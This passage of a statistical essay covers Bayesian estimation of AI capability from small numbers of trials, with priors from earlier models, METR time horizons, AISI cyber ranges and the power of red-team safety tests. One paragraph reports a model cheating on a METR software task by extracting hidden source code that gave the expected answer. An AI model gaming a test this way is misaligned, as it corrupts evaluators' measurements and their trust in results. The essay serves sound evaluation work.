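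In the running example, the Beta(2,18) prior gives the model a 42% chance of solving none of ten tasks and about a 10% chance of solving three or more. An evaluator can check the prior by judging whether those chances seem right. A uniform prior gives the model a 45% chance of solving six or more of ten tasks that earlier models mostly failed, which few evaluators would accept.

By this test, one of the priors in the coding and reasoning example looks rather strong. It puts 95% of its probability on a spread between domains of less than 0.2 in log-odds, which is about 5 percentage points for rates near 50%. The two domains were 37 points apart. Thousands of items easily outweighed the prior, but a spread of 0.2 gives the common mean a weight of about 100 trials. With ten trials per domain, the two estimates would have been almost equal, so anyone who copies this model for a small evaluation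 should widen that prior.

### Separate priors for each question

*Don't Pass@k* uses a simpler method that updates a separate prior for each question in a benchmark. For graded answers, such as wrong, partly right and right, it replaces the Beta distribution with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. Every outcome starts with a count of 1, and each result, old or new, adds 1 to that outcome's count. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total for the question. Each outcome is worth a chosen number of points, and the model's overall score is its expected points per question, averaged over all the questions.

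If there are no old results, every question has a uniform prior. For pass-or-fail questions, a model with an average score of a over N runs then gets an estimate of

(1 + Na)/(N + 2).

This rises steadily with a, so the Bayesian method ranks any set of models in the same order as their average scores. The paper proves the same for graded answers. The Bayesian method adds a measure of uncertainty that doesn't rely on large samples.

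The proof requires every model to have the same number of runs. Otherwise, rankings can reverse. A model that scores 40% on a single run is estimated at 46.7%, ahead of a model that scores 42% over ten runs and is estimated at 43.3%. The estimates can also be far off, as when a model that solves 3 of 30 questions on one run is estimated at 36.7%. Uniform priors on 30 separate questions make it nearly certain in advance that the average lies between 40% and 60%, so they are much less neutral than a single uniform prior on the overall rate. Partial pooling avoids this by estimating the questions' general difficulty from the results.

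To find how many runs a ranking needs, the researchers ran models 80 times on each of four mathematics contests with a few dozen problems each. They then resampled the runs 100,000 times and counted how many runs it took for the ranking of 11 models to match the 80-run ranking and stay the same. This took an average of 27.1 runs for BrUMO 2025 and 44.2 for HMMT 2025. Ranking by the chance of at least one success in several attempts, a popular alternative, took at least 48.5 and 69.5 runs, respectively. In the slowest resampled series, the ranking took 75 runs to settle for AIME 2024 and did not settle within 80 for AIME 2025. With 20 models, the ranking did not settle for any of the four contests.

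Most of those runs went toward separating models with nearly equal scores. Ten runs were enough to rank the models roughly in all four contests, with a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. In a simulation with 30 questions, 80 runs put two models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% in the right order 84% of the time, and 199 runs did so about 95% of the time.

A second simulation tested whether results from older versions of models would speed this up. Eight simulated models had average success rates from 30% to 75%, and each then received a random update. The true ranking changed in about 86% of 50,000 repetitions. The researchers gave the updated models priors based on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 runs of the originals. All of these priors improved the ranking when there were few new runs, but the 16-run prior made it worse once there were more. Old results may be more useful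 after real updates, because the simulation drew new success rates for every question, while a question that was easy for an old model will usually be easy for its successor.

### Predicting a new model's scores

Evaluators in 2026 can draw on many earlier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in its scores, and used this pattern to fill in missing scores. To test the method, they predicted the scores of 27 models, using a few of each model's own scores and the scores of models released before it.

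When the prediction for a typical new model used one of that model's own scores, the median error was 9.2 points. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 14 points, and for benchmark scores between 50% and 80% the prediction should carry only as much weight as about 8 to 12 trials. Dozens of earlier models can therefore supply a useful prior, but a few dozen new trials will outweigh it.

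The reported error fell to 4.83 points with five of the new model's scores and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the method's error on the hidden scores, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero, so only about a sixth of the hidden scores have errors below the overall median. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing the new model's answers to a few questions with the stored answers of models that already have scores.

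Earlier results can also make a test more efficient without acting as a prior on the final estimate. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) describe each model by a short list of abilities and each question by the abilities it requires. The new model's list starts from the mean and covariance of the earlier models' lists, and each answer updates it, giving a predicted chance of success on every question in the benchmark.

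They then correct the average prediction much as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score. Suppose the earlier models imply a 10% success rate on every question, but the new model solves 30% of a random selection. The estimate is 10% plus the 20-point gap, or 30%, so the wrong prediction doesn't bias it. The more accurate the predictions, the less the estimate depends on which questions were sampled. In experiments on two sets of benchmarks, Wu and colleagues matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth as many questions. However, the method measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions that earlier models have already answered, and its guarantee holds only for large samples. It therefore wouldn't help an evaluator with ten new tasks.

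*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same predictions to build intervals that remain valid even if the evaluator checks them after every answer. In the paper's simulations, the intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from its predecessors. Choosing questions at random often worked about as well as using the predictions to choose them. With these methods, misleading predecessors increase the number of trials needed but don't make the intervals invalid.

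### When a new model doesn't resemble its predecessors

A Bayesian posterior lacks that protection. Suppose the seventh model can solve 50% of the tasks and solves 5 of 10. The Beta(2,18) prior pulls the estimate down to 23%, and the posterior probability that the model's capability is 50% or more is only about 0.1%. After 50 successes in 100 trials, the estimate is still only 43%.

Whether pooling helps depends on how unusual the new model is. This table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points, with and without the prior:

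| New model's true rate | 10 trials, score alone | 10 trials, pooled | 100 trials, score alone | 100 trials, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 27.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

With ten trials, pooling improves the estimate if the true rate is between about 3% and 31%, which covers most models like the earlier six. Outside that range it makes the estimate worse, and for a model far more capable than those six, it underestimates the capability. That is the most worrying error in an evaluation for dangerous capabilities.

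Pooling assumes that the evaluator has no reason, before testing, to expect one model to do better than another. This is rarely true of a new model. If the six earlier models came out in the order listed, from 2% to 22%, a straight line fitted to their scores predicts about 23% for the seventh, well above their mean of 10%. With the prior mean at 23% and the same weight of 20, three successes in ten trials give an estimate of 25% instead of 16.7%. If a developer has promised extra safeguards at 20%, only the estimate based on the trend reaches that threshold. Trends can fail too, as AISI found when Mythos Preview exceeded its forecast.

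*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that a small, old or narrow collection of earlier models can misrepresent a new family and bias its estimates towards outdated patterns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their predictions for the newest third of models were worse when they used only the oldest third than when they used only the middle third. Removing the models whose scores most resembled the new model's also made predictions worse, while removing other models from the same developer made no clear difference. An evaluator should therefore choose recent predecessors with similar scores, whoever made them.

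An evaluator who suspects a jump can also lower the prior's weight before testing. If the new model could easily differ from the old ones by 15 points instead of 6.5, the weight falls from 20 to 3. The typical error after ten trials then drops from 27 points to 15 if the true rate is 50%, but rises from 3 points to 7 if the new model performs like its predecessors.

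## Results that contradict the prior

Suppose the new model solves eight of the ten tasks. The usual update turns the Beta(2,18) prior into Beta(10,20), with a mean of 33%, which fits neither the prior nor the data. Under the prior, a success rate of 33% or more had only a 0.5% chance, and a model with a true rate of 33% would solve eight or more of ten tasks only about once in 300 tests. Averaging the prior with the data makes sense when both are imprecise measurements of the same thing. Here they disagree so strongly that at least one of them is probably wrong, so their average is probably wrong too.

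### Checking the prior against the result

A prior implies a probability for every possible score before the test starts. Statisticians call these probabilities the *prior predictive distribution*. The probability of s successes is the chance of that score at each rate p, averaged over the prior density π(p):

P(s) = ∫ P(s | p) π(p) dp.

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed using this distribution to criticise a statistical model. In his *prior predictive check*, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed. With the Beta(2,18) prior, higher scores are always less probable, so this sum is the chance of scoring at least as high as the observed result. For eight successes the chance is 0.0086%, or about 1 in 11,600. For three it is 10%, which is unremarkable.

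The posterior alone does not show whether the prior and the data disagreed. An evaluator who started from a uniform prior and saw 9 successes in 28 trials would also end up with Beta(10,20).

A tiny probability shows that some assumption is wrong but doesn't identify which. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov (2006) therefore split the check into two steps. The evaluator first checks whether the data fit any success rate. Fifty successes followed by 50 failures would fit none. A server might have broken down halfway, and changing the prior wouldn't help. If the data pass, the evaluator compares the number of successes, which for independent trials carries all the data's information about the rate, with the prior predictive distribution. A result far out in the tail is a *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the prior made the rates that fit the data very improbable. Eight successes in ten trials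 fit a rate of 80% well, so their tiny probability under the prior indicates a conflict of this kind.

A conflict matters less when there is plenty of data. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the same prior gives an estimate of 79%, close enough to the observed 80% for most purposes. A vague prior can pass the check by predicting very little. For example, a uniform prior makes every score from 0 to 10 equally probable, so no score can conflict with it.

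### Leaving room for a wrong prior

Box's check can give the evaluator a reason to stop relying on the prior, but it doesn't supply a new estimate. It also reveals a problem with Beta(2,18), which assigns a probability of about one in 250 billion to success rates above 80%. Hardly anyone who says "about 10%, but I'm not sure" is that certain the rate isn't above 80%.

A *mixture prior* deals with both problems. Suppose the evaluator puts 90% of the prior probability on Beta(2,18) and 10% on a uniform distribution, to allow for the chance that earlier models are a poor guide to this one. Each part updates in the usual way, and probability also shifts toward the part under which the observed result was more likely.

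The probability of exactly eight successes was 0.0077% under Beta(2,18) and 9.1% under the uniform distribution. The likelihood ratio is about 1,180, so the odds on the uniform part rise from 1:9 to about 131:1, and its share of the probability rises to 99%. The uniform part's estimate after eight successes is 75%, so the combined estimate is also about 75%. For three successes, the two probabilities are 6.9% and 9.1%, a ratio of only 1.3. The uniform part's share rises from 10% to 13%, and the combined estimate is 19%.

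| Successes in 10 | Chance of that many or more under Beta(2,18) | Estimate from Beta(2,18) alone | Uniform part's share afterwards | Estimate from the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10% | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 20% | 29% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 23% | 56% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.26% | 27% | 83% | 53% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 30% | 96% | 65% |
| 8 | 0.009% | 33% | 99% | 75% |

Eight successes in ten trials therefore override the prior, while three hardly change it. Three successes are about equally probable whether the prior is sound or useless, so they give no reason to abandon it, but eight are over a thousand times more probable if it is useless.

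Lowering the prior's weight doesn't have the same effect as using a mixture. A prior with a mean of 10% and a weight of five trials gives an estimate of 23% after three successes and 57% after eight. This estimate moves more than the mixture's when the result is ordinary and less when it is extraordinary. Discounting old data by a fixed amount has the same drawback.

The 10% share is a judgement, but it matters mainly for middling results. With a share of 1%, the estimate would still be 72% after eight successes and 17% after three, but after five it would be 26% instead of 38%. After five successes, the evaluator should run more trials before quoting a single number, because belief is split between one part centred on 23% and another centred on 50%, and few of the evaluator's reasons support the 38% in between. An evaluator with a record of past forecasts can use it to set the share. If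 two of the last 20 models landed far outside their forecasts, 10% is about right.

### Other explanations for a surprise

A mixture prior can show that Beta(2,18) predicted the result badly, but that doesn't establish that the model is capable. The prior may be wrong, the test may be faulty, the model may have been lucky, or someone may have reported the best of many results.

Luck is the easiest explanation to assess. A model with a true success rate of 10% would solve eight or more of ten tasks about once in 2.7 million tests.

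Selection can make an ordinary result look impressive. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on ten tasks each and reports only the best score. If the true rate is 10% with every prompt, the best score will be three or more 77% of the time, so a reported 3 of 10 would be almost no evidence of a higher rate. The best score would be eight or more only once in about 134,000 such searches. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a stronger form of selection. A model with a 10% chance on each attempt and ten attempts per task will, by this count, solve eight or more of ten tasks about a quarter of the time. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, uses such a count. It reports that this OpenAI model solved all 22 medium and hard tasks in one suite "at least once". That result isn't comparable with a prior about single attempts.

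A faulty test can produce almost any score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Errors can also enter after the trials. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published estimates.

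To separate these explanations, the evaluator can repeat the test on fresh tasks of the same kind, with the prompt and scoring fixed in advance and every result reported. Rerunning the old tasks as well makes the comparison more informative:

| Explanation of the 8 of 10 | Old tasks again | Fresh tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prior was wrong | High | High |
| Lucky attempts, or the best of many results | Low | Low |
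| Leaked answers, or an unusually easy draw of tasks | High | Low |
| A fault in the shared scoring or setup | High | High |

Ten fresh tasks are usually enough. If the prior was wrong and the uniform part of the mixture is a better guide, the model has a 94% chance of solving at least five of them. If its true rate is 10%, that chance is about 1 in 600. If it solves only one, the evaluator shouldn't pool the results into 9 of 20, because a gap as large as 8 against 1 would arise only 0.5% of the time if the two sets were alike. But the first and last rows of the table look the same, so a high score on fresh tasks doesn't rule out a broken scoring program. To rule that out, the evaluator has to read what the model did or have someone else build a separate test.

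OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the older vulnerabilities may have appeared in the model's training data, but the newer ones may also be harder. Scores for earlier models on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an evaluator whose prior is about newly discovered vulnerabilities should update on the 39.0% score.

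### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred software tasks, about 1,000 attempts in all, and checks the successes for cheating. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls with the length of the task, t:

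p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve turns a forecast of the horizon into a prior on the success rate for tasks of any length. If β is 1, a model with a 5-hour horizon should solve about 24% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 12-hour horizon about 43%.

Six attempts at one task provide much less evidence about a model's capability than one attempt at each of six tasks. On tasks near the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed ones about half the time, the correlation between repeated attempts is about 2/3, and six attempts are equivalent to about 1.4 independent trials. METR accounts for this correlation in its confidence intervals by resampling groups of related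 tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast in January 2026, when the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that the next model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours, rather than averaging it with the new result. If the original forecast was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, it gave that outcome about a 1% chance.

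The 12-hour estimate alone didn't justify this. Growth from five hours to 24 over the year implies a horizon of about seven hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was, which is within METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks were long enough to test the model, with only 19 estimated to take more than eight hours. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 2/3, six attempts at each of the 19 would count as about 26 independent trials. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four reliably. If "reliably" means six times out of six, its success rate on these tasks could have been from 30% to 65%. Cotra also relied on evidence outside the test, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

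*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the revised guess. The January median was too low, but the forecast's spread was wide enough to include the result, and the revised guess seems to have been too high.

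Much of the difficulty lay in choosing the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record. Its first set of tasks had given 165 days for models since 2023. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. These trends lead to very different expectations a year after a 5-hour horizon:

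| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Five hours becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 165 days | 4.6 times | 23 hours |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

An evaluator who commits to one row will find contradictions that an evaluator with a mixture of all four would not.

Progress has also fallen short of some expectations of rapid growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that models might have reached an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there had been no large jump.

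The human task times that METR measures models against are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation, which widened the models' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore easier to contradict than a forecast of a particular horizon.

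Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and a model that progresses through the 2-to-30-minute range can beat a forecast without an unusual gain in ability.

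Results can also contradict a prior because the trials test a different kind of work from the one the prior was based on. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while research inside a company is messier. An evaluator who tests a model on such research should expect METR's trend to overpredict the model's success, and shouldn't treat the shortfall as evidence against the trend itself.

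### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The clearest recent result to contradict an expectation comes from AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version of the model also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

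AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin), while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

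| Range | Model | Successes | Estimate from a uniform prior | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 58% | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 92% | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 93% | 76% to 100% |

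For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 trials, while Yellow's later article reports 3 in 10. An evaluator starting from the Beta(2,18) prior would estimate a success rate of 13% from the first result and 17% from the second, so the discrepancy would hardly matter to them.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving the run out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting the run as a failure would lower the estimate to 86% and widen the interval to 65–99%.

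An evaluator who had held the Beta(2,18) prior for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy would have given 12 successes in 12 runs a probability of about 1 in 11 million. The plain update gives an estimated success rate of 44%, while the mixture gives 93%. Neither luck nor selection can explain the result, since AISI counted every completed run. Selection did affect the widely quoted time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of $50, which come from the fastest of the 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

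A fault shared by every run is harder to exclude, because AISI found a configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, as though an attacker already had a foothold. Every run had this advantage, so more runs wouldn't have revealed its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol provides a partial control. If it started with the same access, as Thesis9's account suggests, the extra access alone wasn't enough to solve the range. The next version will test starts outside the network separately from starts with a foothold.

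Published accounts don't give the number of Sol's failed attempts. If Sol failed all of 12 attempts, a uniform prior would give an estimated success rate of 7%, with a Wilson interval from 0% to 24%. If it failed all of five, the estimate would be 14% and the interval would reach 43%. The difference between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is much more certain than Sol's success rate. Even if Sol made only three attempts, randomly shuffling its three failures with Astra's 12 successes would give Sol all three failures only once in 455 times.

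All of these runs were on a single network. If the results of repeated attempts on one network have a correlation of 1/3, 12 attempts count as about 2.6 trials for a prior on hardened networks in general. The estimate from Beta(2,18) would then move only to 20%, while the mixture's would move to about 70%, so the result still depends heavily on how much the evaluator trusts the old prior.

Two other pieces of evidence bear on that trust, and they support different conclusions. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, according to Thesis9. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as much as downwards over time, so a series of upward revisions suggests that AISI's method is too conservative. Irregular's tests used different targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on network attack tasks and 52% on evading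 detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. For an evaluator with a prior on hardened systems in general, a few of those failures would outweigh many more successes on Zero Energy.

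## What repeated failure shows about a capability

Many tests for dangerous capabilities end without a single success. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, never solved the Zero Energy range. A model that fails every trial may still be able to do the task, though developers would like to conclude that it can't. If the model in the running example had a true success rate of 10%, it would fail all ten of its tasks about 35% of the time.

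### The highest rate that fits the failures

If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, all n trials fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a model fails every trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26% after 10 trials, 9.5% after 30 and 1% after 300. A model with a success rate above the bound would succeed at least once in that many trials more than 95% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, so its upper limit after 10 failures is 31%.

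When n is large, the bound is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). For example, a surgeon who has had no complications in 50 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

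A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior gets nearly the same numbers. After n failures the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and its 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), the frequentist bound for one extra failure. The Beta(2,18) prior gives different limits:

| Failures in a row | Exact bound | Rule of three | 95% limit, uniform prior | Mean, uniform prior | 95% limit, Beta(2,18) prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
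| 10 | 26% | 30% | 24% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.2% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

After ten failures, the Beta(2,18) prior gives a smaller upper limit on the success rate than the uniform prior does, because the evaluator already expected a low rate. After 300 failures, it gives a larger upper limit, because its density falls to zero as the rate approaches zero. An evaluator who thinks the model may be completely unable to do the tasks should assign a separate share of the prior probability to rates near zero.

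An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a developer tests 20 dangerous skills ten times each, sees no successes, and enters the 95% upper bound of 26% for every skill in a risk model. The model will then predict about five successes from one attempt at each skill. But if all 20 rates were 26%, the chance of 200 failures in 200 trials would be 0.05²⁰, practically zero.

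### What a clean safety test can establish

Safety testers often count harmful responses instead of solved tasks, so for them a clean result means that no prompt produced a harmful response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. After n harmless responses, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is

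[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If p is 1%, each harmless response lowers the odds on the higher rate by only about half a percent. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts, and cutting them by a factor of ten takes 458. The numbers grow in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Higher harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
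| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The eight test suites Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. A clean result on AdvBench cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3.

Solving the formula for p instead of n gives the lowest rate that a test of a given size can address. For a test of at most N prompts that has to cut the odds by a factor of F, it is roughly

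2 × ln F / N.

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. At that limit, a test that finds no harm can halve the odds only for harms more common than about 1.4 in 100,000, and cut them tenfold only for harms more common than about 4.6 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For agent tasks, 100,000 attempts is far too high a limit. Ten failures in ten attempts halve the odds only if the higher rate is at least 13%, and cut them tenfold only if it is at least 34%.

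The difficulty arises partly because Kaur compares p with half of p, a comparison that suits a developer who claims to have halved a risk. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model succeeds 1% of the time or never needs 69 failures to halve the odds of the 1% rate and 230 to cut them tenfold.

Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run of the same length that contains one harmful response. When the two hypotheses are harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, both results favour 0.5%, and the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. One harmful response is reassuring here because the tester would expect about five at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. If the lower rate is still half the higher, a single harmful response favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only below about 0.13%. For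 very rare harms, a clean run provides almost no evidence, while one harmful response nearly doubles the odds on the higher rate. A genuine success also proves that the model can produce the output, which no number of failures can disprove.

Clean runs provide no evidence about prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

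### Failures on the same task

All these bounds assume independent trials. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) allows a direct check of this for safety prompts because it includes three sampled responses to each one. One model gave unsafe responses about 31.9% of the time. If every prompt had carried that same risk, the model would have given three safe responses to about 32% of the prompts. It did so for roughly two thirds of them, close to the 68% expected if each prompt always or never produced an unsafe response. Across all the models, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no unsafe response in three samples, and a small group of prompts caused most of the harm.

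Three safe responses to one prompt are therefore worth little more than one as evidence about other prompts. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for such repeats. Ten failures at one simulated network give these upper bounds:

| What the rate describes | 95% upper bound after 10 failures |
| --- | --- |
| Success on that network | 26% |
| Success on similar networks, if repeats have a correlation of 1/3 | 60% |
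| Success on similar networks, if repeats have a correlation of 0.74 | 89% |

Even if an evaluator fails ten times to get a model through one network, they may still have no strong reason to doubt that the model would get through most others.

### When the setup hides the capability

Failures can also share a cause unrelated to the model's capability. The software may lack a tool that the task requires, the budget may be too small, or the model may refuse the task. Let e be the probability that such a cause makes every trial fail even though the model has the capability.

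Suppose a capable model would succeed with probability p in a sound setup, and an incapable one always fails. The incapable model produces n failures with certainty. The capable model produces them with probability e + (1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ, because either the setup hides the capability or it doesn't and the model fails n times by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore

e + (1 − e)(1 − p)ⁿ.

As n grows the second term vanishes, but the first doesn't change. If e is 0.2, no number of failures can cut the odds of capability more than fivefold, so an evaluator who starts at even odds can never go below 17%. For a capable model with a success rate of 30%, the probability of capability falls as follows:

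| Failures | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 7.1% | 18% | 34% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 17% | 33% |

With e at 0.2, ten more trials after the first ten would lower the probability from 18% to 17%. If the same effort went into improving the setup instead and halved e, the probability would fall to 11%. The effect of e on the upper bounds is even larger. If e is above 0.05, every success rate, including 100%, has more than a 5% chance of producing n failures. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate in a sound setup is then 100%, however many trials fail.

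Evaluators can learn more from the same number of trials by dividing them between different setups. Fifteen failures in each of two setups would lower the probability that the model has the capability to 4%, whereas 30 failures in one setup would lower it only to 17%. This assumes that a fault in one setup doesn't make a fault in the other more likely. Two versions of a prompt inside the same software would probably fail together, so the setups have to differ in more than wording.

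Random faults weaken the evidence from repeated failure less than faults that recur on the same tasks. If a model refuses 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, its success rate drops from 30% to 21%. The probability of ten failures in ten attempts then rises from 2.8% to 9.5%, which more trials can offset. If the model always refuses certain tasks, more trials at those tasks reveal nothing further about its capability.

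Kaur recommends estimating how well a procedure works with a *positive control*, which means running the procedure on a reference model that certainly has the capability. If the reference model also fails, the setup is probably at fault. If it succeeds, the evaluator can rule out a broken tool or an impossible task, but not a fault that affects only the new model, such as a refusal.

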